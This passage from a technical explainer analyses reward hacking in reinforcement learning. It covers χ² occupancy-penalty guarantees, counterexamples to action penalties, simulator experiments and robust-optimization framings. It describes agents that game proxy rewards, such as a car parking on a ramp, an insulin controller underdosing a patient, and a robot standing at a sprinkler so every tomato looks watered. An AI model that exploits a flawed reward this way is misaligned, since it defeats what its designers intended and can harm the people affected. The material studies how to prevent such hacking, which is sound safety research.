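$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}} - 1\right)^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}},$$

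which is the $\chi^2$ divergence in its squared-difference form. So $\tilde G - rG$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and solving for $G$ gives the theorem.

Suppose $r = 0.8$, training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1. Then $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, and the guaranteed true gain is $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. The next table keeps the proxy gain at 1 and varies $r$ and the divergence.

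| Correlation r | χ² = 1 | χ² = 2 | χ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.45 | −1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.16 | −3.03 |

A negative entry does not mean that the true reward falls. It means that the theorem allows a fall of up to that size.

### When the guarantee is positive

The guarantee exceeds zero only if

$$\frac{\tilde G}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

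The left side measures how much proxy reward a policy gains for each unit of departure from the base policy. It must exceed 0.6 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.95 at $r = 0.3$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most 1, so a weak proxy leaves only a narrow range of values that meet the condition.

The ratio $\tilde G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the correlation between the density ratio $L$ and the proxy reward under the base policy, because $L - 1$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the average of $(L-1)\tilde Z$ is $\tilde G$. To reach a correlation of 1, a policy must raise or lower the base policy's frequency of each state-action pair by a percentage proportional to how far that pair's proxy reward is above or below the base policy's average.

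Suppose a policy maximizes the proxy by spending all its time in a single state-action pair, where the proxy is 5 standard deviations above average and the base policy spends 1% of its time. The $\chi^2$ divergence is then 99, and the ratio of the proxy gain to the square root of the divergence is $5/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.50. Despite the large proxy gain, the guarantee is positive only if $r$ is above 0.86.

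We can picture the condition by treating the centered rewards and $L - 1$ as vectors, with the correlation between any two equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.8 puts the true reward about 37° from the proxy. The policy improves the true reward if its direction, $L - 1$, is less than 90° from the true reward. This must hold wherever the true reward lies if $L - 1$ is within 53° of the proxy. If $L - 1$ is further away, the true reward could lie on the far side of the proxy, more than 90° from $L - 1$, and the true return would fall. The condition is therefore the best possible for the sign of the gain when we know only $r$ and the policy's direction relative to the proxy.

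The bound on the gain could be tighter. In the example with a guarantee of 0.5, the actual gain must be 0.8, because a proxy gain of 1 with a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1 means that the policy changes occupancy exactly in the direction of the proxy reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves a tighter bound that gives 0.8 here and is positive in exactly the same cases as the original bound.

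### The penalty strength that follows

A designer can train the agent to maximize the guarantee itself. Multiplying the bound by $r\sigma$, a positive constant, does not change which policy comes out best. Neither does dropping the base policy's proxy return, which is the same whatever the trained policy does. What remains is

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

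The ICLR version uses this objective, which explains why its penalty is a square root. The penalty strength is 0 for a perfect proxy and approaches $\sigma$ as the correlation approaches 0. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy standard deviation of 0.05, the penalty strength is 0.03.

The base policy incurs no penalty, so its score equals its proxy return. Any policy that scores higher is guaranteed to have a higher true return than the base policy. If no policy scores higher, the agent does best by keeping the base policy. At this penalty strength, an agent that optimizes the objective exactly therefore cannot hack the reward. A designer can estimate $\sigma$ from recordings of the base policy, but usually cannot measure $r$ directly.

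### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment with four states to prove that no similar theorem holds for an action penalty (Theorem A.5). The following version of their example has $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| State | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy's time | Trained policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
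| C | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| D | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Three quarters of runs start in A or B and stay there. The rest start in C, where the agent can leave for D and never return. The base policy leaves C with about 1% probability per step, so it splits its time in these runs equally between C and D. Both rewards average 0 under the base policy, with a standard deviation of 1. They agree 75% of the time and have opposite signs the other 25%, so their correlation is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

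Suppose training doubles the probability of leaving C to about 2%. This moves 4.2% of the agent's time from C to D. Each unit of time moved gains 2 in proxy reward and loses 2 in true reward, so every policy that raises the proxy return in this example lowers the true return by the same amount. For this policy, that amount is 0.083.

The two policies differ only in C, by one percentage point. Averaged over the trained policy's time, the action KL is about 0.0003. An action penalty would need a strength of about 250 to cancel a gain of 0.083.

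The $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is $1/36$, and its square root is $1/6$. At the theoretical strength of $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} = 0.866$, the occupancy penalty is therefore 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain. (Counting state-action pairs instead of states makes the penalty very slightly larger.) The gain and the square root of the divergence both grow in proportion to the time moved from C to D, so the penalty exceeds the gain however much time is moved. An agent trained with this penalty would keep the base policy.

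Now let $\gamma$ rise to 0.999, with the probability of leaving C scaled down to about 0.1% for the base policy and 0.2% for the trained one. The occupancies in the table, the occupancy penalty, and both changes in return stay the same. The action KL falls to about a tenth of its former value, and the action penalty needs a strength of about 2,600. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the action KL approaches zero and the required strength grows without limit.

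This defeats any penalty that depends only on the average difference in action probabilities and vanishes when that difference does, whether it uses KL divergence, total variation or $\chi^2$. For any penalty strength, some environment with a long enough horizon has a correlated proxy for which the penalized agent earns less true reward than the base policy. The theorem thus shows that no fixed action penalty of this kind guarantees improvement in every environment, but it does not show that an action penalty must fail in a given environment with a known horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a strength above about 250 would deter the doubling, but it would also suppress harmless changes in behavior.

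### Environments where no policy earns a guarantee

Theorem 5.1 holds for every correlated proxy, but it is useful only if some policy makes the bound positive. An agent that can freely reweight the base policy's state-action pairs can always do this by shifting its time slightly toward pairs with higher proxy reward, in proportion to that reward. In most environments an agent cannot reweight them freely, because it cannot choose where it starts and can reach some states only through others.

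Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can leave no policy with a positive guarantee. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where this happens even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards. At $r = 0.5$, their construction amounts to a robot lawnmower that makes one decision each day, with each day independent of the others. It rains on one day in three, and the mower then stays in its shed. On dry days, the base policy mows the front or the back lawn, equally often.

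| Situation | Base policy's share | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, front lawn | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dry, back lawn | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |

Always mowing the front lawn is clearly right, since it raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy return by 0.41. But the $\chi^2$ divergence is $2/3$, so the guarantee is −0.60. A smaller shift towards the front lawn doesn't help, because the ratio of proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.5 for a shift of any size and would have to exceed 0.87 for the guarantee to be positive. An agent trained at the theoretical penalty strength would therefore keep mowing each lawn half the time.

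The mower has no control over rainy days, but they account for much of the disagreement between the two rewards. If the designers changed the proxy's value for rain from −1 to 0.5, the proxy would still favor the same behavior, but its correlation with the true reward would rise from 0.5 to 1. So $r$ depends partly on features of the proxy that have no bearing on what the agent should do, and a low $r$ can make the theory far too cautious.

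Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that general conditions for a positive guarantee are hard to state, and rely on experiments to show that the agent can often improve the bound in practice.

The theorem expresses the gain in true reward in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and the designers may not know how large a standard deviation is. If the true reward ranges from 0 to 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.01 under the base policy, a guaranteed gain of half a standard deviation is only 0.005. The sign of the guaranteed gain does not depend on this scale, so the protection against reward hacking still holds. The guarantee also covers only the average return, so a policy can satisfy it while making rare accidents more common.

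### When only the states matter

If both rewards depend only on the state, Theorem 5.1 holds with state occupancies in place of state-action occupancies. The proof is the same, with averages over states instead of state-action pairs.

The state-only guarantee is at least as strong as the state-action one, because merging all the actions in a state into one entry cannot increase the $\chi^2$ divergence and leaves both returns unchanged. The difference can be large. If the robot vacuum switched from using strong suction 10% of the time to using it always, the $\chi^2$ divergence between its action probabilities on the landing would be $1/0.1 - 1 = 9$. The robot spends 91% of its time there and acts as before at the bottom, so the divergence between state-action occupancies would be $0.91 \times 9$, or about 8.2. The divergence between state occupancies would be 0. If neither reward depends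 on the suction setting, penalizing changes to it does not help protect the true return.

### Why the theory uses χ² divergence instead of KL

$\chi^2$ divergence penalizes time in state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits far more than KL divergence does, because $\chi^2$ depends on the density ratio itself and KL depends only on its logarithm. If the trained policy visits one pair 10 times as often as the base policy does and another pair 1,000 times as often, the ratio is 100 times as large for the second pair, but its logarithm is only three times as large (6.9 compared with 2.3).

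The steeper penalty suits the large errors that a correlation allows in rare state-action pairs. A correlation of 0.8 fixes the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the base policy at 0.6 times the proxy's own, but the error in a rare pair can be far larger because that pair contributes little to the average. If the base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time in a pair, the error there can be as large as 60 standard deviations of the proxy. If the trained policy raises that share to 1%, the proxy gain can include an error of about 0.6 standard deviations.

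The next table repeats this calculation for rarer pairs, with the trained policy making smaller and smaller visits.

| Base policy's share | Trained policy's share | Largest error in proxy gain | √χ² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.036 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

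The possible error and 0.6 times the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence both stay at about 0.6 throughout, while KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 40. So for any fixed strength of KL penalty, a pair can be rare enough that the agent gains more from the proxy's error there than it loses to the penalty.

This argument depends on errors that can be very large in rarely visited states. If the true reward stays between 0 and 1, as assumed in Proposition 3.2, KL divergence does limit the loss of true reward. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so with an occupancy KL of 0.036 the agent can lose at most 0.13 in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used this bound in the 2024 preprint to justify training with KL divergence. It only limits the loss, whereas the $\chi^2$ theorem can also guarantee a gain.

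## Experiments in traffic, insulin, pandemic and gridworld simulators

The theory does not establish how the two kinds of penalty compare on ordinary tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues compared them in four simulators by training agents on a flawed proxy reward and then computing the true reward the agents earned.

### Four tasks and their hacks

Three of the simulators come from the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, including the highway merge in which the trained car stops on the ramp. Liu and colleagues, who reused the simulators in 2026, list the reward terms. In traffic, the true reward is a weighted sum of terms for commute time, acceleration and the gap to the car in front, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed but keeps the weights. The base policy is a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving.

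In the insulin simulator, the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the negative of a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy reflects only the cost of treatment. Smaller doses cost less, so an agent that optimizes only the proxy gives the patient too little insulin. (Laidlaw and colleagues point out that optimizing real health care for cost has already led to racial disparities in access.) The base policy imitates a PID controller, a feedback rule that sets each dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

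The pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population, and the agent sets the level of lockdown after seeing test results. The true reward has four terms: infections (weight 10), political cost (10), a preference for lighter restrictions (0.1), and a preference for gradual changes (0.01). The proxy leaves out political cost. Lockdowns therefore lower the proxy reward very little, and the agent keeps strict ones in place even when infection rates are low, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during the pandemic.

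The fourth simulator, adapted from a 2017 collection of AI safety test environments, is a gridworld, a small maze of squares, in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward is for watering tomatoes, but the proxy reward is for tomatoes the robot perceives as watered. A robot standing at the sprinkler at the end of a narrow hallway perceives every tomato as watered, so an unpenalized agent goes there and stays. Laidlaw and colleagues made the base policy by training a policy on the true reward and then giving it a 10% chance of acting at random, which left room for improvement.

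### How the penalties were compared

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on action probabilities, state occupancy and state-action occupancy, measuring each with both KL and $\chi^2$ divergence. For the occupancy penalties they used their own algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the trained policy's data from the base policy's. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the density ratio, which ORPO uses to adjust the agent's reward at each step. The researchers tried seven strengths for each $\chi^2$ penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, with five random seeds per strength, for a total of about 1,250 training runs. The discount factor was always 0.99, and training in the three more realistic simulators started from the base policy.

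For each strength, they report the median true reward over the five seeds. For each penalty, the main comparison uses the strength with the best median. As Liu and colleagues object, a designer without access to the true reward could not choose a strength this way, so the comparison shows what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning.

### Results at the best penalty strength

The next table gives median true rewards, and higher is better. The figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

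| | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.6 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Best action penalty | −1.29 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −47.5 | −10.24 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, agents hacked the proxy in every simulator. Their losses were 25 times the base policy's in traffic, eight times in insulin and more than double in the pandemic simulator. In the gridworld, they earned 40% of the base policy's reward.

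The gap in true reward between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward gives a rough scale for the other results. In insulin, the best occupancy penalty closed about 86% of this gap. No action penalty beat the base policy at any of the 21 strengths tried. The best action penalty came within 1% of the base policy's true reward, which an agent could also achieve by hardly changing its behavior. This fits the earlier argument that the effects of small changes in action can accumulate.

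The pandemic results follow the same pattern, but the gains are smaller. The best occupancy penalty closed 21% of the gap, and the best action penalty closed less than 1%. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, so much better policies exist. Those policies may spend their time in states that the base policy rarely visits. If so, a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack would also keep the agent away from those states.

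The action penalty did well only in the traffic simulator, where it closed about 73% of the gap, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty. The medians differ by 0.14, and the standard deviations across seeds are 0.12 for the action penalty and 0.06 for the occupancy penalty. With five runs of each, this difference is weak evidence that the occupancy penalty is better.

In traffic, choosing between state and state-action occupancy mattered more than choosing between occupancy and actions. The best state-only $\chi^2$ penalty scored −2.18, barely above the base policy and well below the action penalty. Both traffic rewards include acceleration, which the agent controls directly, so they do not meet the condition for the state-only guarantee. The insulin proxy also depends on actions, because it includes the cost of the doses, and there the state-only $\chi^2$ penalty scored −54.3, worse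 than the state-action penalty at −47.5. In the pandemic simulator, the state-only penalty did better, at −10.68 against −11.17. In the 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend trying both.

In the gridworld, the occupancy penalty beat training on the true reward by 9.17 to 8.54, possibly because the agents did not start from the base policy. The penalty steered the agent towards squares where the base policy spends its time, and that policy was itself a product of the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward alone had to find those squares for itself. In the insulin simulator, an agent that Laidlaw and colleagues pushed away from a known hack also beat training on the true reward, by −10.4 to −43.4. The percentages above therefore measure progress towards what one training method achieved, and the best possible policy could be much better.

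The table also favors occupancy penalties because they come in two types, which gave them twice as many settings from which to pick the best. This does not explain their lead, because either state-action penalty, used alone in all four simulators, still beats the best action penalty in each. The state-action $\chi^2$ penalty gives −1.15, −47.5, −11.17 and 9.17, and the state-action KL penalty gives −1.25, −48.9, −11.73 and 7.32.

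The theory favors $\chi^2$ over KL, and the best $\chi^2$ occupancy penalty did better than the best KL one in three of the four simulators. The difference was large only in the gridworld, where the best KL result was 7.62. The argument for $\chi^2$ concerns states like the sprinkler square, which the base policy has little reason to visit and where the proxy's error is very large. In the pandemic simulator, KL did slightly better, at −10.24 against −10.68 for $\chi^2$.

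### How precisely a designer must choose λ

A penalty is of limited use if it works only in a narrow range of strengths, even if it does well when ideally tuned. The next table shows how many strengths of each penalty gave a median true reward above the base policy's. Each $\chi^2$ penalty was tested at seven strengths, and each KL penalty at 13 in traffic and 14 in the other environments.

| | χ² action | χ² state | χ² state-action | KL action | KL state | KL state-action |
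|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Insulin | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Gridworld | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

In the gridworld, action penalties seemed the least sensitive to the choice of strength, but their gains were small. With KL, every strength from 0.008 to 16, a 2,000-fold range, beat the base policy's median of 5.86. The medians in that range were between 6.10 and 6.33, while the occupancy KL penalties that worked gave medians between 6.61 and 7.62. Part of the action penalty's gain may also be an artifact, because at a strength of 16 the agent should be almost indistinguishable from the base policy, yet its median was 6.13. If 6.13 is the fairer baseline, the best action penalty gained 0.20 instead of 0.47.

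Traffic shows how abruptly a weak penalty can fail. These are the results for the state-action $\chi^2$ penalty, again in thousands:

| λ | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At a penalty strength of 0.00002, the median is good but the standard deviation is enormous. Three runs scoring about −1.35 and two scoring about −57, the level of a complete hack, would produce these figures. A median over five seeds can therefore look good even when two agents have hacked. At the best strength, 0.00004, the small standard deviation shows that no agent hacked. Because this is only twice the strength at which some agents hacked, a designer would want a margin of safety. Adding one does little harm in traffic, where a penalty five times stronger than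 the best one still beats the base policy.

The range of useful penalty strengths was much narrower in the insulin simulator. The state-action penalty beat the base policy only for $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 0.025 with $\chi^2$ and from 0.006 to 0.03 with KL, a fivefold range in each case. At weaker settings, the agent hacked to some degree, and its true reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell. At stronger settings, its true reward also dropped below the base policy's, to −113.3 with $\chi^2$ at $\lambda = 0.05$ and −127.3 with KL at $\lambda = 0.3$.

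The theory does not predict the failures at high strength. At $\lambda = \sigma$ (0.05 in this simulator), the $\chi^2$ theorem rules out hacking for any correlated proxy if the agent optimizes the objective exactly. The insulin agent started from the base policy and still ended with a much lower true reward, so it cannot have optimized the exact objective. Errors in the estimated density ratio or unstable training could be responsible. Strong action penalties had a milder version of the same problem, with a median of −88.6 at the highest KL strength.

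A penalty that is too weak can also do worse than no penalty. In the gridworld, unpenalized agents earned 2.35, while agents with a state-only KL penalty of 0.016 earned 0.82 and those with the weakest state-action $\chi^2$ penalty earned 0.53. In the pandemic simulator, a state-only KL penalty of 0.006 gave a median of −58.1, about twice the unpenalized loss, though results varied widely across seeds.

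For $\chi^2$, the seven strengths run from 1% to 100% of $\sigma$, the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The best occupancy result came at 20% of $\sigma$ in all four simulators. The formula $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ gives this strength when the correlation $r$ is 0.98. The proxies may be that strongly correlated with the true rewards under the base policies, because their flaws appear mainly in unusual situations. Or the formula, which guards against the worst true reward that a given correlation allows, may give a stronger penalty than these tasks need.

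In the robot vacuum example, the action penalty had to be 79 times as strong as the occupancy penalty to cancel the same gain from falling. The sweeps give little support to this part of the argument, because no simulator showed a ratio close to that. In traffic, the weakest KL penalty at which the median run beat the base policy was 0.00025 for actions and 0.0001 for state-action occupancy, a ratio of 2.5. In the pandemic simulator, an action penalty of 0.006 was enough to bring the median back to the base policy's level, while the occupancy penalties had to be 0.012. In the gridworld, the action penalty had to be only a tenth as strong as the occupancy penalty.

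The last two ratios are surprising, because state-action KL is never smaller than action KL when both are exact. At the same $\lambda$, a hack should therefore incur at least as large a penalty for occupancy as for actions. The discriminator may have underestimated how far the agents had moved. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code updated its discriminator too few times, which would have this effect. Another possible explanation is that an action penalty applies immediately at every step, whereas with an occupancy penalty the agent has to learn which earlier actions led to a penalized state. Action penalties stopped the hacks at ordinary strengths. Where occupancy penalties did better, it was mostly because they allowed more improvement once the hack was gone.

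### Divergence as a sign of hacking

If occupancy divergence is better to penalize than action divergence, it should also be a better indicator that an agent has started to hack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the 2024 preprint by dividing each training run into ten segments and recording the action KL and the occupancy KL from the base policy in each. They counted a segment as hacking if the agent had a higher proxy reward than the base policy but a lower true reward.

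They scored each divergence by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a larger divergence than a randomly chosen non-hacking segment. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Occupancy KL | Action KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
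| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy KL detected reward hacking better than action KL in every simulator, and the size of its lead matches the training results. In traffic, where action penalties worked well, action KL was almost as good at detecting hacks. In insulin, where action penalties never beat the base policy, action KL ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

The comparison may favor occupancy somewhat because it pools runs trained with different penalties. Many of the successful agents were trained to keep their occupancy close to the base policy's while remaining free to change their actions, so they have a low occupancy KL by design and can have a high action KL without hacking. A fairer test would use only runs trained without a penalty or with an unrelated safeguard.

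A high AUROC means that some threshold separates most hacking segments from the rest. A designer also needs examples already labeled with the true reward to find that threshold.

### Stopping training early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another way to limit reward hacking, which is to stop training before the hacking begins. In their 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their penalties with an ideal version of this method. They trained agents on the proxy reward without a penalty, checked the true reward at every iteration, and kept the policy with the highest, so no real stopping rule could do better.

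| | Base policy | Ideal early stopping | Best KL occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −2.24 | −1.25 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −78.3 | −48.9 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −9.18 | −10.24 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.82 | 7.62 |

In traffic and insulin, early stopping gained almost nothing or did slightly worse than the base policy. Unpenalized training in these simulators never produced a policy much better than the one it started from. The occupancy penalty must therefore lead the agent to policies that optimizing the proxy alone would not have reached, rather than just slowing its progress toward the hack.

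The pandemic simulator is the exception. Ideal early stopping closed about 32% of the gap there, more than any of the penalties, including the later $\chi^2$ penalties. Training on the proxy evidently improved the agent's behavior at first. The result varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.9, but it shows that an occupancy penalty can miss improvements that the agent finds without one.

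### Why action divergence misjudges the tomato policies

In the 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of the tomato gridworld to show that the two divergences can rank the safety of policies differently. They compare a base policy that waters tomatoes fairly well, a desired policy that waters them better, and a hacking policy that goes to the sprinkler. The hacking policy is closer to the base policy than the desired policy is when measured by action KL, but the desired policy is closer when measured by the difference in occupancy, because it and the base policy both spend most of their time among the tomatoes.

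In this case, the hacking policy scores higher than the desired policy at every $\lambda$ under an action KL penalty. It has the higher proxy return, because the proxy rewards reaching the sprinkler so heavily, and it also incurs the smaller penalty. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the base policy score higher than both. The gridworld sweep showed a similar pattern, in which agents hacked under weak action penalties and stayed near the base policy's level under stronger ones.

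With an occupancy penalty, the hacking policy still has the higher proxy return but now incurs the larger penalty, so the desired policy scores higher than the hack once $\lambda$ is large enough. The desired policy must also score higher than the base policy, which incurs no penalty. If any $\lambda$ large enough to put the desired policy ahead of the hack also cancels its gain over the base policy, no suitable $\lambda$ exists.

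This can happen. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable penalty strength $\lambda$ in four gridworlds, one of them about watering tomatoes. For each of ten seeds, it compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, using occupancy penalties based on KL and on the square root of $\chi^2$. In many cases, no $\lambda$ ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. The comparison covered only these three fixed policies, and training an agent with the penalty might have found another policy that beats the safe one. But the results show that the favorable ordering in the tomato example does not hold in every gridworld, or even for every set of policies in the same gridworld.

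### Hacks that the experimenters already knew

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the size of their networks and the settings of their training algorithm mainly to make sure that unpenalized agents would hack. This makes sense for testing a safeguard, which has nothing to prevent if agents behave well. However, the experiments therefore cannot show how often such hacks arise (Pan and colleagues' smaller networks did not hack the traffic proxy), or how much the penalties reduce performance when the proxy is harmless and an unpenalized agent would have improved.

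The experiments also relied on knowledge of the true reward in less visible ways. The gridworld's base policy came from training on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. In the 2024 insulin experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when the discriminator received only the parts of the agent's observations that they say matter most for the reward, such as the glucose readings. Someone who did not know what the true reward measured might have selected the wrong parts, and the penalty cannot respond to changes in anything left out of the discriminator's input.

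In all four hacks, the agent also stays for a long time in a situation where the base policy seldom does: a car parked on a ramp, a patient with persistently high blood sugar, a lockdown that outlasts the outbreak, and a robot standing at a sprinkler. An occupancy penalty is well suited to such hacks. None of the simulators isolates the harder case in which the proxy is wrong about something the base policy does regularly, as in the earlier four-state example.

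Finally, every simulator had the same effective horizon. Varying the horizon within a single simulator would directly test the prediction that action penalties become less reliable as it grows.

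## Training against the worst true reward the proxy allows

A policy's proxy return minus a penalty equals its return under the worst reward in a certain set around the proxy. The penalty determines which rewards are in the set. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead start with the set of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, and derive the objective from it.

### The set of rewards behind a penalty

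Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved the general result. For any convex penalty $\Omega$ on the state-action occupancy,

$$\max_\pi \Big[J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\,\Omega(\mu_\pi)\Big] = \min_{R'} \Big[\max_\pi J(\pi, R') + \lambda\,\Omega^*\Big(\tfrac{\tilde R - R'}{\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

On the right, an imagined adversary replaces the proxy $\tilde R$ with another reward $R'$ to make the best achievable return as low as possible. The convex conjugate of $\Omega$, written $\Omega^*$, determines how heavily the adversary is penalized for each change. Husain and colleagues also show that the best policy under the $\Omega$ penalty is optimal for the adversary's reward without any penalty.

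For many common penalties, the worst true reward the proxy allows has the form $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V$ is a function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. In the discounted sum of these rewards, each $V(s')$ cancels against the next step's $V(s)$, and only $V$ of the starting state remains. Every policy therefore earns the same return, so the agent can't gain by exploiting this reward.

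Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the details for KL divergence and its relatives. Suppose the proxy overstates the true reward of each state-action pair by $\Delta(s,a)$, which may be negative. For a KL penalty on occupancy, the set contains every $\Delta$ for which the average of $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ under the base policy is at most 1. For all of them,

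$$J(\pi, \tilde R - \Delta) \;\ge\; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}).$$

The two sides are equal when $\Delta$ is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the density ratio, so this is the worst error for that policy. The robot vacuum that learned to drive over the edge spends 5.5 times as long at the bottom of the stairs as the base policy. With a KL penalty on state occupancy at $\lambda = 0.73$, the worst reward is 1.25 below the proxy at the bottom and 0.43 above it on the landing. A step at the bottom therefore earns 0.68 less than a step on the landing under the worst reward, whereas it earns 1 more under the proxy.

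For a KL penalty on actions, the average of $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ over the base policy's actions must be at most 1 in each state separately. The adversary can lower the reward of some actions in a state only by raising the reward of others there, so it cannot lower the value of the state itself. At the bottom of the stairs, where both policies act alike, the worst reward equals the proxy. The entire correction, 134 at $\lambda = 58$, applies to the single step of driving over the edge. An action penalty thus protects against errors in the proxy's reward for particular actions, but the robot's proxy gives the wrong reward for being at the bottom of the stairs.

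For the square-root $\chi^2$ penalty in ORPO, the set contains every error $\Delta$ with mean 0 and standard deviation at most $\lambda$ under the base policy. The next table shows the largest error that each of the two occupancy penalties allows in a single rare state-action pair.

| Base policy's share of time in the pair | KL occupancy penalty | Square-root χ² occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|
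| 1 in 100 | 4.6λ | 9.9λ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2λ | 100λ |
| 1 in a million | 13.8λ | 1,000λ |

Only the $\chi^2$ set includes the very large errors that a correlation permits in rare pairs.

### Kosoy's unknown penalty

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, is an earlier treatment of the same problem. It extends quantilization, introduced by Taylor in 2015, in which the designer assumes an unknown cost that is never negative and averages at most 1 under a trusted distribution of choices. Kosoy turns this cost into a penalty term in the reward of a Markov decision process. If the penalty depends only on the state and action, the worst one falls entirely on the pair with the highest density ratio. A policy that spends five times as long on the ramp as the base policy could then incur an average penalty of 5, so limiting the worst case means limiting the largest density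 ratio. Under Kosoy's assumption the proxy can only overstate the true reward, while a correlated proxy can also understate it. The post shows that the resulting policy needs no memory of earlier states and that an algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this to exact solutions. Both results concern environments with finitely many states and actions.

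### The worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and a fixed mean and standard deviation there. The mean and standard deviation do not affect which policy comes out best, so they set them to 0 and 1. The agent then maximizes its return under the worst reward in the set:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{Z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z].$$

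The correlation is an average over the base policy's behavior. A change of measure, as in the proof of Theorem 5.1, lets us write the return as an average over the same behavior, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}[L\,Z]$, where $L$ is the density ratio.

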